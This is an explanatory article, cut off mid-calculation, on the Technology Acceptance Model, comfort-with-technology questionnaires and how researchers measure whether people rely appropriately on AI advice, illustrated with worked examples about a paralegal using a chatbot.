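# Technology acceptance, self-reported comfort with technology, and reliance on AI

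## What the Technology Acceptance Model says and what reliance on AI means

The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) is a theory from information systems research about why people use or don't use a new computer system. Fred Davis proposed that use depends on whether a person believes the system is useful and easy to use. The model dates from 1989, when the systems studied were electronic mail and word processors. Researchers now ask AI users the model's questions, along with simpler ones about how comfortable they feel with technology in general, and some treat the answers as a guide to who will rely on what an AI system produces. It is unclear whether the answers predict what people do with AI or only what they say about it, partly because using a system is different from relying on it.

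A paralegal might find a chatbot easy to use, open it every working day and intend to keep doing so, yet discard half of its answers. She would score near the top on TAM's questions, but in the middle on a measure of how often she acted on the chatbot's answers. Both results would be correct, because she has accepted the technology and relies on it about half the time. Her behaviour is reasonable, since a quick first draft can be worth asking for even if she discards every second one.

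### From beliefs to use

Davis started from the theory of reasoned action, a general account of behaviour by the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen. The theory holds that people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitude toward the behaviour (how good or bad they feel about doing it) and the subjective norm (whether they think the people who matter to them believe they should do it). The theory covers almost any deliberate act, which made it too general for Davis's purpose. Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023) note in their review, *Technology Acceptance Model*, that it had no variables specific to technology. Earlier studies of computer use relied on unvalidated rating scales, and the ratings correlated only weakly with actual use.

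Davis therefore replaced the general attitude with two narrower beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how strongly a person believes that a system would improve their job performance. Perceived ease of use is how strongly a person believes that using a system would be free of effort. Six statements measure each belief, and respondents rate them on a seven-point scale. One usefulness statement is "I would find the system useful in my job", and one ease-of-use statement is "Learning to operate the system would be easy for me".

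The design of a system shapes the two beliefs, which shape the intention to use it, and that intention leads to use. Ease of use also affects usefulness, since people tend to expect more benefit from a program that takes less effort. Usefulness has the stronger influence of the two beliefs, and in some versions of the model it affects use directly as well as through intention. Davis first included attitude as a link between the beliefs and the intention, but the final model leaves it out.

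The Technology Acceptance Model assumes that people weigh a system's benefit against the effort of using it. Marikyan and Papagiannidis trace the ease-of-use belief to the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of self-efficacy, a person's judgement of how well they can carry out a given task. Ease of use is thus partly a belief about the system and partly a belief about oneself, so comfort with technology can influence it. But the belief is still about one system. Someone who is comfortable with computers in general may find a particular program very hard to use, and someone who dislikes computers may find a chatbot easy because it accepts ordinary sentences.

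### Davis's two studies

*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) draws its evidence from 152 people and four programs. In the first study, 112 employees of an IBM laboratory in Toronto rated an email system and a file editor already in use there, and reported how much they currently used each. In the second, 40 business students in Boston tried two programs for drawing charts and graphics, rated them, and predicted whether they would use them. The correlations below pool the two programs in each study.

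| | Study 1: 112 IBM employees, e-mail and file editor | Study 2: 40 business students, two graphics programs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Current use, as users reported it | Future use, as users predicted it |
| Correlation with perceived usefulness | .63 | .85 |
| Correlation with perceived ease of use | .45 | .59 |

A correlation of .63 means the usefulness scores account for about 40% of the variation in reported use. The .45 correlation for ease of use corresponds to about 20%. When Davis put both beliefs into one regression, ease of use lost most of its connection with use. Davis took this as a sign that ease of use increases use mainly by making a system seem more useful.

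Both outcomes were self-reported. The IBM employees said how often they used the systems, and nobody checked their answers. The students had no use to report, so they predicted it. The highest correlation in the table, .85, comes from the student study. Asking students whether a graphics program would help with their work, and then whether they would use it, is asking nearly the same question twice. The correlation shows that the two answers agree, but not how many of the 40 students would have gone on to use the program.

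Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) added intention to the tests in a second article that year, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, which followed 107 students who were new to a word processor. The intentions students stated after a one-hour introduction correlated .35 with their use 14 weeks later, accounting for about 12% of the variation in use. The intentions they stated at the end of the 14 weeks, when they also reported their use, correlated .63 with it, accounting for about 40%. Use was again self-reported. The gap between the two correlations gives some reason for caution about studies that collect beliefs, intentions and use on a single form, because answers correlate more strongly when people give them at the same time. Within a few years, other researchers, including Szajna (1996) in *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, began to compare TAM scores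 with recorded use.

### What later versions added

Davis and the information systems researcher Viswanath Venkatesh extended the model in 2000, as TAM2, to explain where the belief in usefulness comes from. They brought back the subjective norm and added four other variables. One of these, output quality, is a person's impression of how well the system performs the task. It is the TAM2 variable most closely related to whether a system's answers are good. TAM3, published in 2008, added an explanation of where the belief in ease of use comes from, with sources that include computer anxiety (apprehension about using computers) and computer self-efficacy. According to TAM3, a nervous person initially expects a new system to be hard to use, then adjusts that expectation after some practice. Marikyan and Papagiannidis report that TAM3 accounted for 40% to 53% of the variation in intention and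 about 36% of the variation in use.

*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) compared eight rival models, including TAM, and merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). The eight models contained 32 variables in all, while UTAUT has four main causes. Perceived usefulness and closely related variables became "performance expectancy", and perceived ease of use became "effort expectancy". The other two causes are social influence, which is much the same as the subjective norm, and facilitating conditions, meaning a person's belief that the organisation and its equipment will support them in using the system. The first three affect intention, while facilitating conditions affect use directly. Four moderators (age, gender, experience with the system, and whether use is voluntary) change the strength of these effects.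 For example, Venkatesh and colleagues expected performance expectancy to matter more to men and to younger workers, and social influence to matter most where an employer requires the system and the user is new to it. With the moderators included, UTAUT accounted for about 70% of the variation in intention, compared with 17% to 53% for the eight older models.

The 70% figure is for what people intend, and it depends on the moderators, which make the model much more complicated than Davis's. A question such as "how comfortable are you with technology?" is closely related to attitude, self-efficacy and anxiety. Venkatesh and colleagues' model, the best known in the field, gives these three variables no direct effect even on intention. In their data, attitude toward a system predicted intention only in models that lacked the beliefs about usefulness and ease. They concluded that the link was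 spurious because people who expect a system to be helpful and easy both like it and intend to use it. They treated self-efficacy and anxiety similarly, as influences that affect intention only by changing how easy the system seems. Some later researchers have argued for putting attitude back.

### From attitude to appropriate reliance

The programs in Davis's studies, such as a mail system and a file editor, gave no advice, so once people had decided to use them, they had nothing further to accept or reject. A chatbot's user, however, must decide whether to accept each answer. Users of some of the systems behind UTAUT already faced this kind of decision. One of the four organisations that Venkatesh and colleagues studied was a bank that required its analysts to run a portfolio analyser when they assessed accounts. The researchers took the length of use from system logs, which are better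 evidence than memory, but an analyst who ran the program for an hour and then ignored its output would have counted as a heavy user.

It helps, then, to follow the paralegal through the stages separately, because she can be high on one and low on the next.

Her attitude toward using the chatbot is whether she likes using it and thinks it a good idea. Trust is a more specific attitude. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. She would not need to trust the chatbot if she could check every answer at a glance, but she does when she cannot be sure of an answer and stands to lose something if it is wrong. She may like the chatbot a great deal because it is quick and polite, yet trust it very little on points of law.

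Some researchers instead define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. This willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude, so two studies that both report "trust in AI" may have measured different stages.

Her intention is her plan to use the chatbot, next week or next month, and it is the outcome most TAM studies measure. Her use is actually opening the program and typing a question. A log can record this or she can report it herself, and the two may differ. Measuring her intention or use doesn't show what she does with the chatbot's answer.

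A person relies on a chatbot when they act on its output, for instance by copying a citation into a brief or by changing their own view of a deadline to match the chatbot's. Reliance is an act, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without much of the other. Someone with little trust in the system may follow its answer because it is late and there is no time to check. Someone who trusts it may still look everything up because their firm's rules require it. Lee and See accordingly distinguish the two, and say that trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely.

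The last stage is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Lee and See start by observing that people often fail at this. Some operators reject automation that would have helped them, while others follow it when it is wrong, which is overreliance. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for about a day and ran aground because its automated navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

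Some invented numbers show how little the earlier stages settle about this one. Suppose the paralegal gets 40 answers in a week, of which 30 are right and 10 wrong, and she accepts 20. In one version of the week, all 20 that she accepts are right. She has rejected every wrong answer, at the price of throwing out 10 good ones, and has dealt correctly with 30 answers of the 40. In another version she accepts all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones, and rejects 20 that were right. Now she has dealt correctly with 10 of the 40. Her attitude, her intention, her hours of use and even her rate of reliance could be identical in the two weeks. Only a researcher who knew which answers were right could tell them apart. (The exact measures that experimenters use for this compare a person's answers before and after the AI's advice.)

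A TAM score could predict use very well without indicating how a person handles a wrong answer. It could also predict reliance quite well, if the people who find a system useful are those who follow it. The theory does not settle this, because Davis designed it to explain whether people would use a system at all. At the time, the practical worry was that managers and professionals resisted computers, so more use was the goal, whereas more use of AI advice is sometimes worse.

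### Predictors, mediators and moderators

Claims about comfort and reliance also turn on three statistical terms that are easy to confuse.

A predictor is a variable that varies with an outcome. If people who rate a system as more useful state a stronger intention to use it, then perceived usefulness predicts intention. In the organisations where use was voluntary, Venkatesh and colleagues found coefficients for this link of .55 just after training, .60 a month after the system was introduced and .61 after three months, where 0 means no link. A predictor need not cause the outcome. Attitude predicted intention in several of their models, but they argued that it did not itself affect intention.

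A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. Just after training, workers who were more anxious about computers had weaker intentions to use the new system. Venkatesh and colleagues interpreted perceived ease of use as the mediator, because anxiety makes a system seem harder to use and the apparent difficulty puts people off. If this is right, anxiety should not predict intentions among workers who find the system equally easy to use.

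A moderator is a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. Experience with a system moderates the effect of ease of use on people's intention to use it. Among the same voluntary users, the coefficient linking ease of use to intention was .22 just after training, .03 a month after introduction and .05 after three months. Ease of use mattered when the system was new to people, but had little to do with their plans to use it once they had learned it.

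The same variable can be a predictor or a moderator, depending on what a researcher tests. Researchers using innovation diffusion theory, one of the eight older models, had treated voluntariness as a predictor by testing whether it affects intention directly. In TAM2, Venkatesh and Davis treated it as a moderator by testing whether it changes the effect of other people's opinions. They found that those opinions mattered only where use was compulsory, and then only among people with little experience of the system. Testing a moderator requires adding an interaction term to the analysis, which compares the strength of one link at different levels of the other variable.

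Researchers who study technology use often call a variable a "moderator" when they have tested it only as a predictor. There seems to be no count of how common this is, but the mistake is easy to make because "moderator" sounds like a word for background traits such as age, gender and comfort with technology. The distinction matters for reliance on AI. Suppose that people who are comfortable with technology follow an AI's advice ten percentage points more often than others, whether the advice is right or wrong. Comfort then predicts reliance, and these people benefit more from good advice but are also harmed more by bad advice. If they instead follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often, comfort moderates the effect of the AI's accuracy on what people do, and is a sign of appropriate reliance. A study that reports only how often people followed the AI cannot distinguish the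 two cases.

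## What comfort questionnaires ask and what reliance measures record

Some questionnaires that measure comfort with technology cover one program, some cover AI as a whole, and others cover anything from a phone to a car's navigation system. Depending on the questionnaire, a high score can mean that a person likes technology, is good at it, finds it effortless or feels confident with it. Measures of reliance vary just as much, so two studies can both report a link between comfort and reliance even though they measured different kinds of comfort and different kinds of reliance.

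### One program, AI, or technology in general

Davis's ease-of-use statements concern one system, and researchers adapt them by changing its name. The teachers in *Preschool Teachers’ Technology Acceptance During the COVID-19*, for example, rated statements about "the educational technology". The four ease-of-use items had a reliability, or internal consistency, of .87. This measure normally runs from 0 to 1 and is high when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. Researchers can easily do the same for AI by changing "Learning to operate the system would be easy for me" to "Learning to operate the chatbot would be easy for me".

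A small change of wording can alter what a scale measures. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, examined a twelve-item trust scale written for automation, which researchers often adapt by changing "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable". They had 1,485 people observe trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of a chatbot and a self-driving car. The scale reached somewhat acceptable quality only after the researchers removed items and scored trust and distrust separately. This result is a good reason to check reworded ease-of-use items too, but it doesn't show that they fail, because the study tested trust scales.

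Ease-of-use items about "AI" are also hard to interpret because the term covers many different programs. One person rating "I would find AI easy to use" may think of a chatbot, and another may think of the software that screens loan applications at their bank, so the average of their ratings doesn't measure how easy either program is to use.

Even when a questionnaire names a chatbot, it is unclear what "ease" covers, because typing a question is easy but judging the answer may be hard. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (Wolfe, Price and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds for measuring self-efficacy separately from ease of use. Venkatesh and colleagues had not given self-efficacy a direct role. Workers who use AI have to interpret uncertain outputs and decide how closely to supervise them, and someone who finds the program effortless may have little confidence in doing either. Wolfe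 and colleagues therefore measured ease of use, self-efficacy and anxiety separately in their survey of 2,257 employees of a consulting firm.

Other scales are about AI as a whole. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) includes the AI Attitude Scale, which has four items rated from 1 to 10. One item, "I believe that AI will improve my work", is close to perceived usefulness. Another, "I think I will use AI technology in the future", measures behavioural intention. Using this scale to predict intention would therefore be partly circular.

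The participants in that study also filled in the Affinity for Technology Interaction scale, whose items don't mention AI. Franke, Attig and Wessel (2018), in *A Personal Resource for Technology Interaction*, define affinity as the tendency to engage actively in intensive interaction with technology. They based it on the need for cognition, a personality trait marked by enjoyment of effortful thinking. The nine items, rated from 1 to 6, include "I like testing the functions of new technical systems". "Technical systems" covers apps and other software as well as whole devices such as phones and televisions. Someone who loves exploring how devices work but expects AI to make the world worse would score high on this scale and low on the AI Attitude Scale.

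The Technology Readiness Index, which the marketing researcher A. Parasuraman published in 2000, is also about technology in general. Its 36 items (16 in a 2015 revision) fall into four groups: optimism, innovativeness, discomfort and insecurity. An optimism item might concern whether new technology improves people's lives. Discomfort means feeling overwhelmed by technology or not in control of it. An enthusiast who feels overwhelmed may get the same total score as someone who is calm and indifferent.

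People who feel confident with technology in general need not feel confident with a particular system. Ninaus, Kober and colleagues (2013), in *Neural substrates of cognitive control under the belief of getting neurofeedback training*, asked 20 people to move bars on a screen with their brain activity. The bars were a recording that nobody could control. Participants also completed Guido Beier's questionnaire on control beliefs, which measures how far people think they can master technology. Those with stronger control beliefs rated their success at moving the bars lower (a correlation of −.46), so a researcher who used the general score to estimate how much control people felt over this system would have got the direction wrong. Perhaps people who are used to controlling technology notice sooner when they can't, but a sample of 20 is too small to say much about why.

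### Liking, effort, skill and confidence

Beier's questionnaire has eight items on a five-point scale and a reliability of .89. One item, "I really enjoy finding a solution for technological problems", is about enjoyment, and another is about confidence in being able to solve most such problems oneself. The high reliability means that people who report one usually report the other, but they are different and could have different effects on whether a person checks an AI's answer.

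Deborah Compeau and Christopher Higgins published the best-known scale of computer self-efficacy, or confidence in using computers, in 1995. A German university's catalogue entry for the scale, Lehrstuhl für Mediendidaktik und Wissensmanagement's *Computer Self-Efficacy Measure*, lists ten items, a ten-point confidence rating and a reliability of .80. Scales like this include items that describe different amounts of help. In *Measuring SES-related traits relating to technology usage* (2025), respondents rate whether they can use specialised software with "just the built-in help for assistance", and whether they can use it when someone shows them how first.

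But some self-efficacy scales don't separate confidence from ease. *Measuring the concept of PID literacy* (2022) includes the statement "It is easy for me to accomplish my computer goals", which could be one of Davis's ease-of-use items if a program's name replaced "computer". Another statement in the set is about staying calm when the computer causes difficulties, which is close to the opposite of computer anxiety.

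A questionnaire's name is a poor guide to its content. The items on a form called the *Technology Acceptance Scale* have little to do with Davis's model. One is "I am very curious about new technical developments", and none is about a particular system. An older affinity scale had a similar mismatch. Its developers defined affinity as positive feeling towards technology but included items about skill, such as knowing how to deal with malfunctions, as Lezhnina and Kismihók (2020) point out in *A multi-method psychometric assessment of the affinity for technology interaction (ATI) scale*.

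Researchers also describe Franke and colleagues' affinity scale in different ways. *The same, only different* describes a four-item version as a measure of "general comfort and willingness to engage with technology". *Needs and Attitudes of Older Chronic Back Pain Patients towards a Wearable* describes the full version as a measure of users' "ability to cope with technology". In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) used affinity and control beliefs as the two measures of dermatologists' "technology expertise". None of these descriptions fits the scale's items very well, because the items are mostly about liking to explore technical systems and putting effort into it, which someone can do without being comfortable, coping well or having any expertise.

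These distinctions matter because people who score high on one kind of content don't always score high on the others. *Progress through technology?* has data from about 3,000 people studying from home, who completed a German scale with four items each on acceptance (liking new technology), competence (not being afraid of failing with it) and control (believing that success with it depends on oneself). Acceptance correlated .52 with competence and .37 with control, and competence correlated .35 with control, so any two share only about 12% to 27% of their variation. The twelve items together still had a reliability of .87, so high reliability for a whole scale doesn't prove that it measures one thing.

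Franke and colleagues' affinity scale does better on this test. Lezhnina and Kismihók reanalysed the answers of 240 Americans and concluded that the items measure one thing, with a reliability of .90. The third item, about dealing with technical systems mainly because one has to, was the exception. It correlated with the other items at .14 to .26, while the others correlated with each other at .46 to .85. This makes sense, because an enthusiast with a computer-based job may also use technology mainly out of necessity.

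Many studies have no room for a nine-item scale. *ATI-S* (Wessel, Attig and Franke, 2019) offers a four-item version for such studies, and other researchers use a single item. *Inclusion of technology affinity in self scale* (Henrich, Kleespies and colleagues, 2022) introduces a picture item that uses overlapping circles to represent how close a person feels to technology. The item's correlations with two longer affinity scales ranged from .44 to .68. *Use of technology in old age* asked people over 60 whether they were generally interested in technologies and offered three possible answers.

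A survey might instead use the single statement "I find new technology easy to use". A person could agree because they are skilled, because they buy only simple products, or because someone else sets everything up. With only one item, a researcher has no other answers to compare it with, so they can't calculate internal consistency. Short scales also make real effects harder to detect. The statement is about ease of use, like Davis's measure, but it covers technology in general, like Franke and colleagues' affinity scale, so it can't replace either.

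| Questionnaire | Object | Main content | Items | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM ease of use | One named system | Effort of learning and using it | 6 (4 in the preschool study) | .87 in the preschool study |
| AI Attitude Scale | AI in general | Expected benefit, intention to use | 4 | – |
| Affinity for technology interaction | Technical systems in general | Enjoying and putting effort into exploring them | 9 | .90 |
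| Beier's control beliefs | Technology in general | Confidence in solving problems, enjoyment | 8 | .89 |
| Technology Readiness Index | Technology in general | Optimism, innovativeness, discomfort, insecurity | 36 or 16 | – |
| Computer self-efficacy | Computers and software | Confidence, with more or less help | 10 | .80 |
| "I find new technology easy to use" | New technology in general | Ease, possibly skill | 1 | Cannot be calculated |

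A finding that affinity predicts reliance on an AI adviser would thus be about people who like exploring technology. It would not show whether people who find the adviser easy to use also rely on it more.

### Measuring what a person does with advice

Most laboratory measures of reliance come from research on how people take advice from each other. A participant answers a question, sees advice, and answers again, and researchers compare the two answers to see the advice's effect. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used this design with 348 participants, who made predictions such as whether someone in a census profile earned more than $50,000 a year. The advice came from one or more AI systems and included an explanation.

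There are five common measures:

- **Agreement rate** = cases in which the final answer matches the AI's ÷ all cases
- **Switching rate** = cases in which the person changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's
- **Weight of advice** = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)
- **Relative AI reliance** = cases in which the person switches to the right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right
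- **Relative self-reliance** = cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

Weight of advice measures reliance on numerical advice. Suppose someone first estimates that a repair will take 40 hours, sees the AI's estimate of 60, and settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5, because the person moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

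The formula gives no result if the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. If the two are very close, a small change in the estimate can give a large value. For example, someone who goes from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 has a weight of advice of 3. Averages can also mislead, since a group average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the group adopted the advice and the other half ignored it. The formula also leaves out the true answer, so it doesn't measure whether the person was right to move to 50 hours. That move was a mistake if the repair takes 40 hours, and too small if it takes 60.

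The two relative measures do depend on the true answer. Suppose the paralegal from the earlier example answers 20 yes-or-no questions about whether a client can still appeal. For each question, she gives her own answer, sees the chatbot's, and answers again. Her first answers and the chatbot's are each right on 13 of the 20 questions. Both are right on 8, both are wrong on 2, only the chatbot is right on 5, and only she is right on the other 5.

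On the 5 questions where only the chatbot is right, she switches 4 times, so her relative AI reliance is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. On the 5 where only she is right, she keeps her answer twice, so her relative self-reliance is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. Her switching rate is 70%, or 7 switches in 10 disagreements. If she keeps her answer whenever the chatbot agrees with it, her final answers match the chatbot's on 17 questions, or 85%. She is now right on 14 questions, one more than before.

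The table adds two invented colleagues, who start with the same answers and see the same advice. The cautious colleague switches to 2 of the 5 right answers in the advice and keeps 4 of their own 5 right answers. The discerning colleague switches to all 5 and keeps 3 of their own.

| | Paralegal | Cautious colleague | Discerning colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 85% | 65% | 85% |
| Switching rate | 70% | 30% | 70% |
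| Relative AI reliance | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Final answers right | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The paralegal and the cautious colleague get the same number of questions right through opposite habits, so a study that recorded only accuracy would find no difference. The discerning colleague agrees with the chatbot and switches answers as often as the paralegal does, but is better at choosing when to do so.

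Adding the two relative measures gives a rough test of whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows the AI in a random 70% of disagreements will on average have a relative AI reliance of 0.7 and a relative self-reliance of 0.3. These add up to 1, as they would for any other percentage, so a sum above 1 suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad to some degree. The paralegal and the cautious colleague both reach 1.2, and the discerning colleague reaches 1.6. With only five questions of each kind, a sum of 1.2 could easily be luck.

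The relative measures leave few cases to analyse, because they exclude every case in which the person and the AI initially agree. Küper and colleagues had 223 dermatologists classify 24 sets of skin images each, for 5,352 classifications in total. Of these, 1,384 counted towards relative AI reliance, an average of about six per dermatologist, and 569 towards relative self-reliance, an average of between two and three. A percentage based on two or three decisions is hard to link to a person's comfort score.

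### Why agreement is not reliance

Agreement is the easiest measure to collect, because participants don't have to give an answer before seeing the AI's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people used-car listings together with an AI's judgment of whether the price was reasonable. Participants decided once, after seeing the AI's judgment, and matched it in 69.5% of cases. There is no way to tell how many of those matches the AI caused, because a participant who already thought a car was overpriced before seeing the AI agree is recorded the same way as one who had no idea and followed the AI.

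Participants would sometimes have agreed with the AI even if they had ignored it. The AI in this experiment was right 75% of the time. A participant who ignores it and judges 90% of the cars correctly, making mistakes unrelated to the AI's, will agree with it whenever both are right (0.90 × 0.75) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.25), which comes to 70% of cases. A second participant who also ignores the AI but judges only 60% of the cars correctly will agree with it in 55%. Their agreement rates differ by 15 percentage points even though neither relies on the AI.

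Mishra and colleagues could still learn something from how often participants agreed with the AI, because they randomly assigned them to four versions of the display. Random assignment makes the groups similar in how often their members would have agreed anyway, so a difference between groups probably comes from the display. Researchers can't randomly assign how comfortable people are with technology. If comfortable people happen to be better at a task, they will agree more often with an AI that is usually right, even if they ignore it.

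Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this point into their definition. They treat the person's own answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, between which the person then chooses. Reliance is the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation, given that the two differ:

Reliance = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

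If the recommendations are the same, there is nothing to choose between and reliance has no value. In an experiment, the switching rate as defined above estimates this probability. (Dividing the paralegal's 7 switches by all 20 questions would give 35%, which mixes how often she follows the chatbot with how often they disagree.)

Guo and colleagues also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, because it depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose that a chatbot is right in 80% of its disagreements with the paralegal, and that she has no way to tell which ones. Her best policy is to follow it every time, but the usual definition would count the 20% of disagreements in which it is wrong as overreliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare how often a person follows the AI with how often a perfectly rational person would follow it given the same information. People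 overrely if their rate is higher and underrely if it is lower.

This separates the mistake of following the AI too often or too seldom from the mistake of following it in the wrong cases. The 20 questions can illustrate the calculation if we assume, generously, that a perfectly rational reader could tell from each question which answer to believe whenever the two differ. That reader would get 18 questions right, missing only the two on which both answers were wrong. Always trusting the chatbot or always trusting oneself gives 13, so choosing between them can add at most 5 right answers.

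The paralegal got 14 answers right. A rational reader who had to follow the chatbot in 7 of the 10 disagreements, as she did, but picked the best 7, would get 16. So of the 5 correct answers she could have gained, she lost 2 by following the chatbot too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and another 2 by following it in the wrong disagreements, which they call discrimination loss. Each loss is 0.4 of the possible gain. The discerning colleague has the same reliance loss and no discrimination loss. Training that made the paralegal more sceptical of chatbots in general might reduce the first loss without changing the second.

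The method requires researchers to know what a rational person could have worked out from the information on the screen, which is feasible for a dataset of census profiles and much harder for legal advice. They also need the person's own first answer to every question. The usual definition is easier to apply and still usefully describes what happened, as long as nobody assumes that following a wrong answer always shows poor judgement.

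### When there is no first answer

People talking with a chatbot rarely give a clear first answer of their own. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that the older measures suit systems that output a single label but fail when people converse with a language model. The model may influence how a person frames the problem several turns before they form an opinion. Its answer can be partly right, and the person may use only one paragraph of it. Someone may accept all of its arguments and still decide the other way, which leaves it unclear whether they relied on it.

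Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the person's final version, how its influence develops from turn to turn, and whether people click on sources or otherwise check what they read. These measures are closer to how people use chatbots, but they have the same problem as agreement. A person may keep a sentence because they checked it and found nothing to change.

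The difficulty is greater when an AI agent does the whole task. A programmer who hands an agent a day's work has no program of their own to compare with the agent's. Researchers could ask the programmer to write one first, but that would take the day the agent was supposed to save, and someone who has just written the program will review the agent's version with unusual care. Without a first answer, researchers can't calculate the switching rate, the weight of advice or either relative measure. They can still calculate an agreement rate, the share of the agent's work that the programmer accepts, but it has the same weakness as before.

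Reliance on an agent involves different decisions: whether to hand over the task, how much of the result to inspect, and whether to accept it. Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of overreliance covers the first, since it includes delegating decisions inappropriately as well as accepting wrong outputs. They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that a person overrelies if they rely on the model and don't achieve what they wanted. This measure doesn't require the person to give a first answer, but Guo and colleagues' objection about hindsight applies to it. A programmer who sensibly delegates to an agent that succeeds 95 times in 100 will count as overrelying the other five times.

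Researchers can solve part of this problem by giving people an agent's work with known faults in some places, then counting how many faults each person accepts and how much sound work they needlessly redo. The two counts roughly correspond to following bad advice and rejecting good advice. A missed fault is still ambiguous, because the person may have trusted the agent and not looked, or looked carefully and lacked the skill to see it. Recording which parts they opened and tested helps distinguish these cases. A separate group that does the task without the agent can show how often people make the same mistake on average, but not how often the particular person whose comfort score the researcher wants to explain would make it.

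## Why comfort with technology could raise, lower or not affect reliance

People who are comfortable with technology could plausibly rely on AI more than others do, less, or about as much. Comfort may make people trust an AI system, so that they follow it more often whether it is right or wrong. It may come with skill at spotting the system's errors, which would reduce overreliance and change nothing else. Or it may affect whether people open the program, but not what they do with its answers. These mechanisms can also cancel out, so a study that finds no overall link between comfort and reliance may have missed a large effect.

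### Trust, skill and access

Comfort with technology could raise reliance by increasing trust. Someone who is used to new software may find a chatbot easy to use, take this as a sign that the system is well made, and believe its answers more readily. Similarly, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) found in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* that experienced online shoppers' trust in a shop depended partly on how easy its website was to use. Because such trust applies to the whole system rather than to particular answers, it should make a person more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. This would raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

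If comfort with technology makes people rely more on AI, they could do better or worse, depending on how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI and its users disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. If comfort raises the chance of following any answer by ten percentage points, comfortable people accept 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones than other people do. They overrely more but still get 6 more questions right. If the AI were right on only 20 of the 100, they would get 6 more wrong.

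Comfort with technology probably has a modest effect on reliance, because it has to affect trust, which in turn has to affect whether people follow the AI. If comfort correlated .4 with trust, trust correlated .4 with following the AI, and comfort had no other influence, the correlation between comfort and following would be .4 × .4 = .16. Comfort would then account for less than 3% of the variation in following.

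Comfort could instead come with skill. People who spend a lot of time with software see it fail in many ways, and may know that a chatbot can cite a court case that doesn't exist. Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026), in *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, propose that AI literacy reduces overreliance. They use "literacy" to mean the knowledge and skill to evaluate AI outputs, recognise their limits and check them. They present no data and leave the proposition for others to test. If they are right, and comfortable people are also more literate, comfortable people should accept fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones.

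The second condition is doubtful. In Costa and colleagues' framework, ease of use leads employees to use generative AI more, while literacy leads them to use it responsibly, and an employee may find AI easy to use without being literate in it, or the reverse. Comfort scores also don't measure skill.

Skill with technology may also do little to help people catch some of a chatbot's mistakes. Knowing that chatbots invent citations gives the paralegal a reason to look a case up, but she needs to know court procedure to notice that a chatbot has miscounted the days left to appeal. Her experience with computers might make her more suspicious of chatbots in general without helping her choose which answers to suspect. She would then reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, the opposite of the trust mechanism's effect.

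Finally, comfort may lead people to use a tool more often without changing how they treat its answers. This mechanism is the closest to TAM, which links ease of use to use. Suppose that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and that two employees both accept 75% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The comfortable employee asks it 100 questions a month and accepts 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The other asks 20 questions and accepts 12 right answers and 2 wrong ones. The comfortable employee brings five times as many errors into the firm's work, only because they ask more questions.

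A laboratory experiment would miss this difference, because the experimenter shows everyone the same amount of advice. A survey of the firm's chatbot users could also mislead, because employees who are uncomfortable with technology but use the chatbot anyway probably have some other motive, such as an unusually high opinion of AI. Less comfortable users might therefore trust AI more than comfortable users do, even if comfort and trust are unrelated in the firm as a whole.

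| What comfort does | Opening the tool | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Share of all advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises trust | Probably more often | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Comes with skill at spotting errors | No clear prediction | Unchanged | Higher | Slightly lower, if the AI is usually right |
| Affects access only | More often | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

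The last column is the easiest of the three to measure but the weakest test. If comfortable people follow a slightly smaller share of advice, it could be because they have skill or because they are a little more suspicious of everything. The two relative measures would distinguish between these explanations.

### An effect that the total hides

Suppose again that an AI is right in 80% of its disagreements with users. Comfortable users follow 75% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, while other users follow 68% and 48%. The share of all advice that each group follows is:

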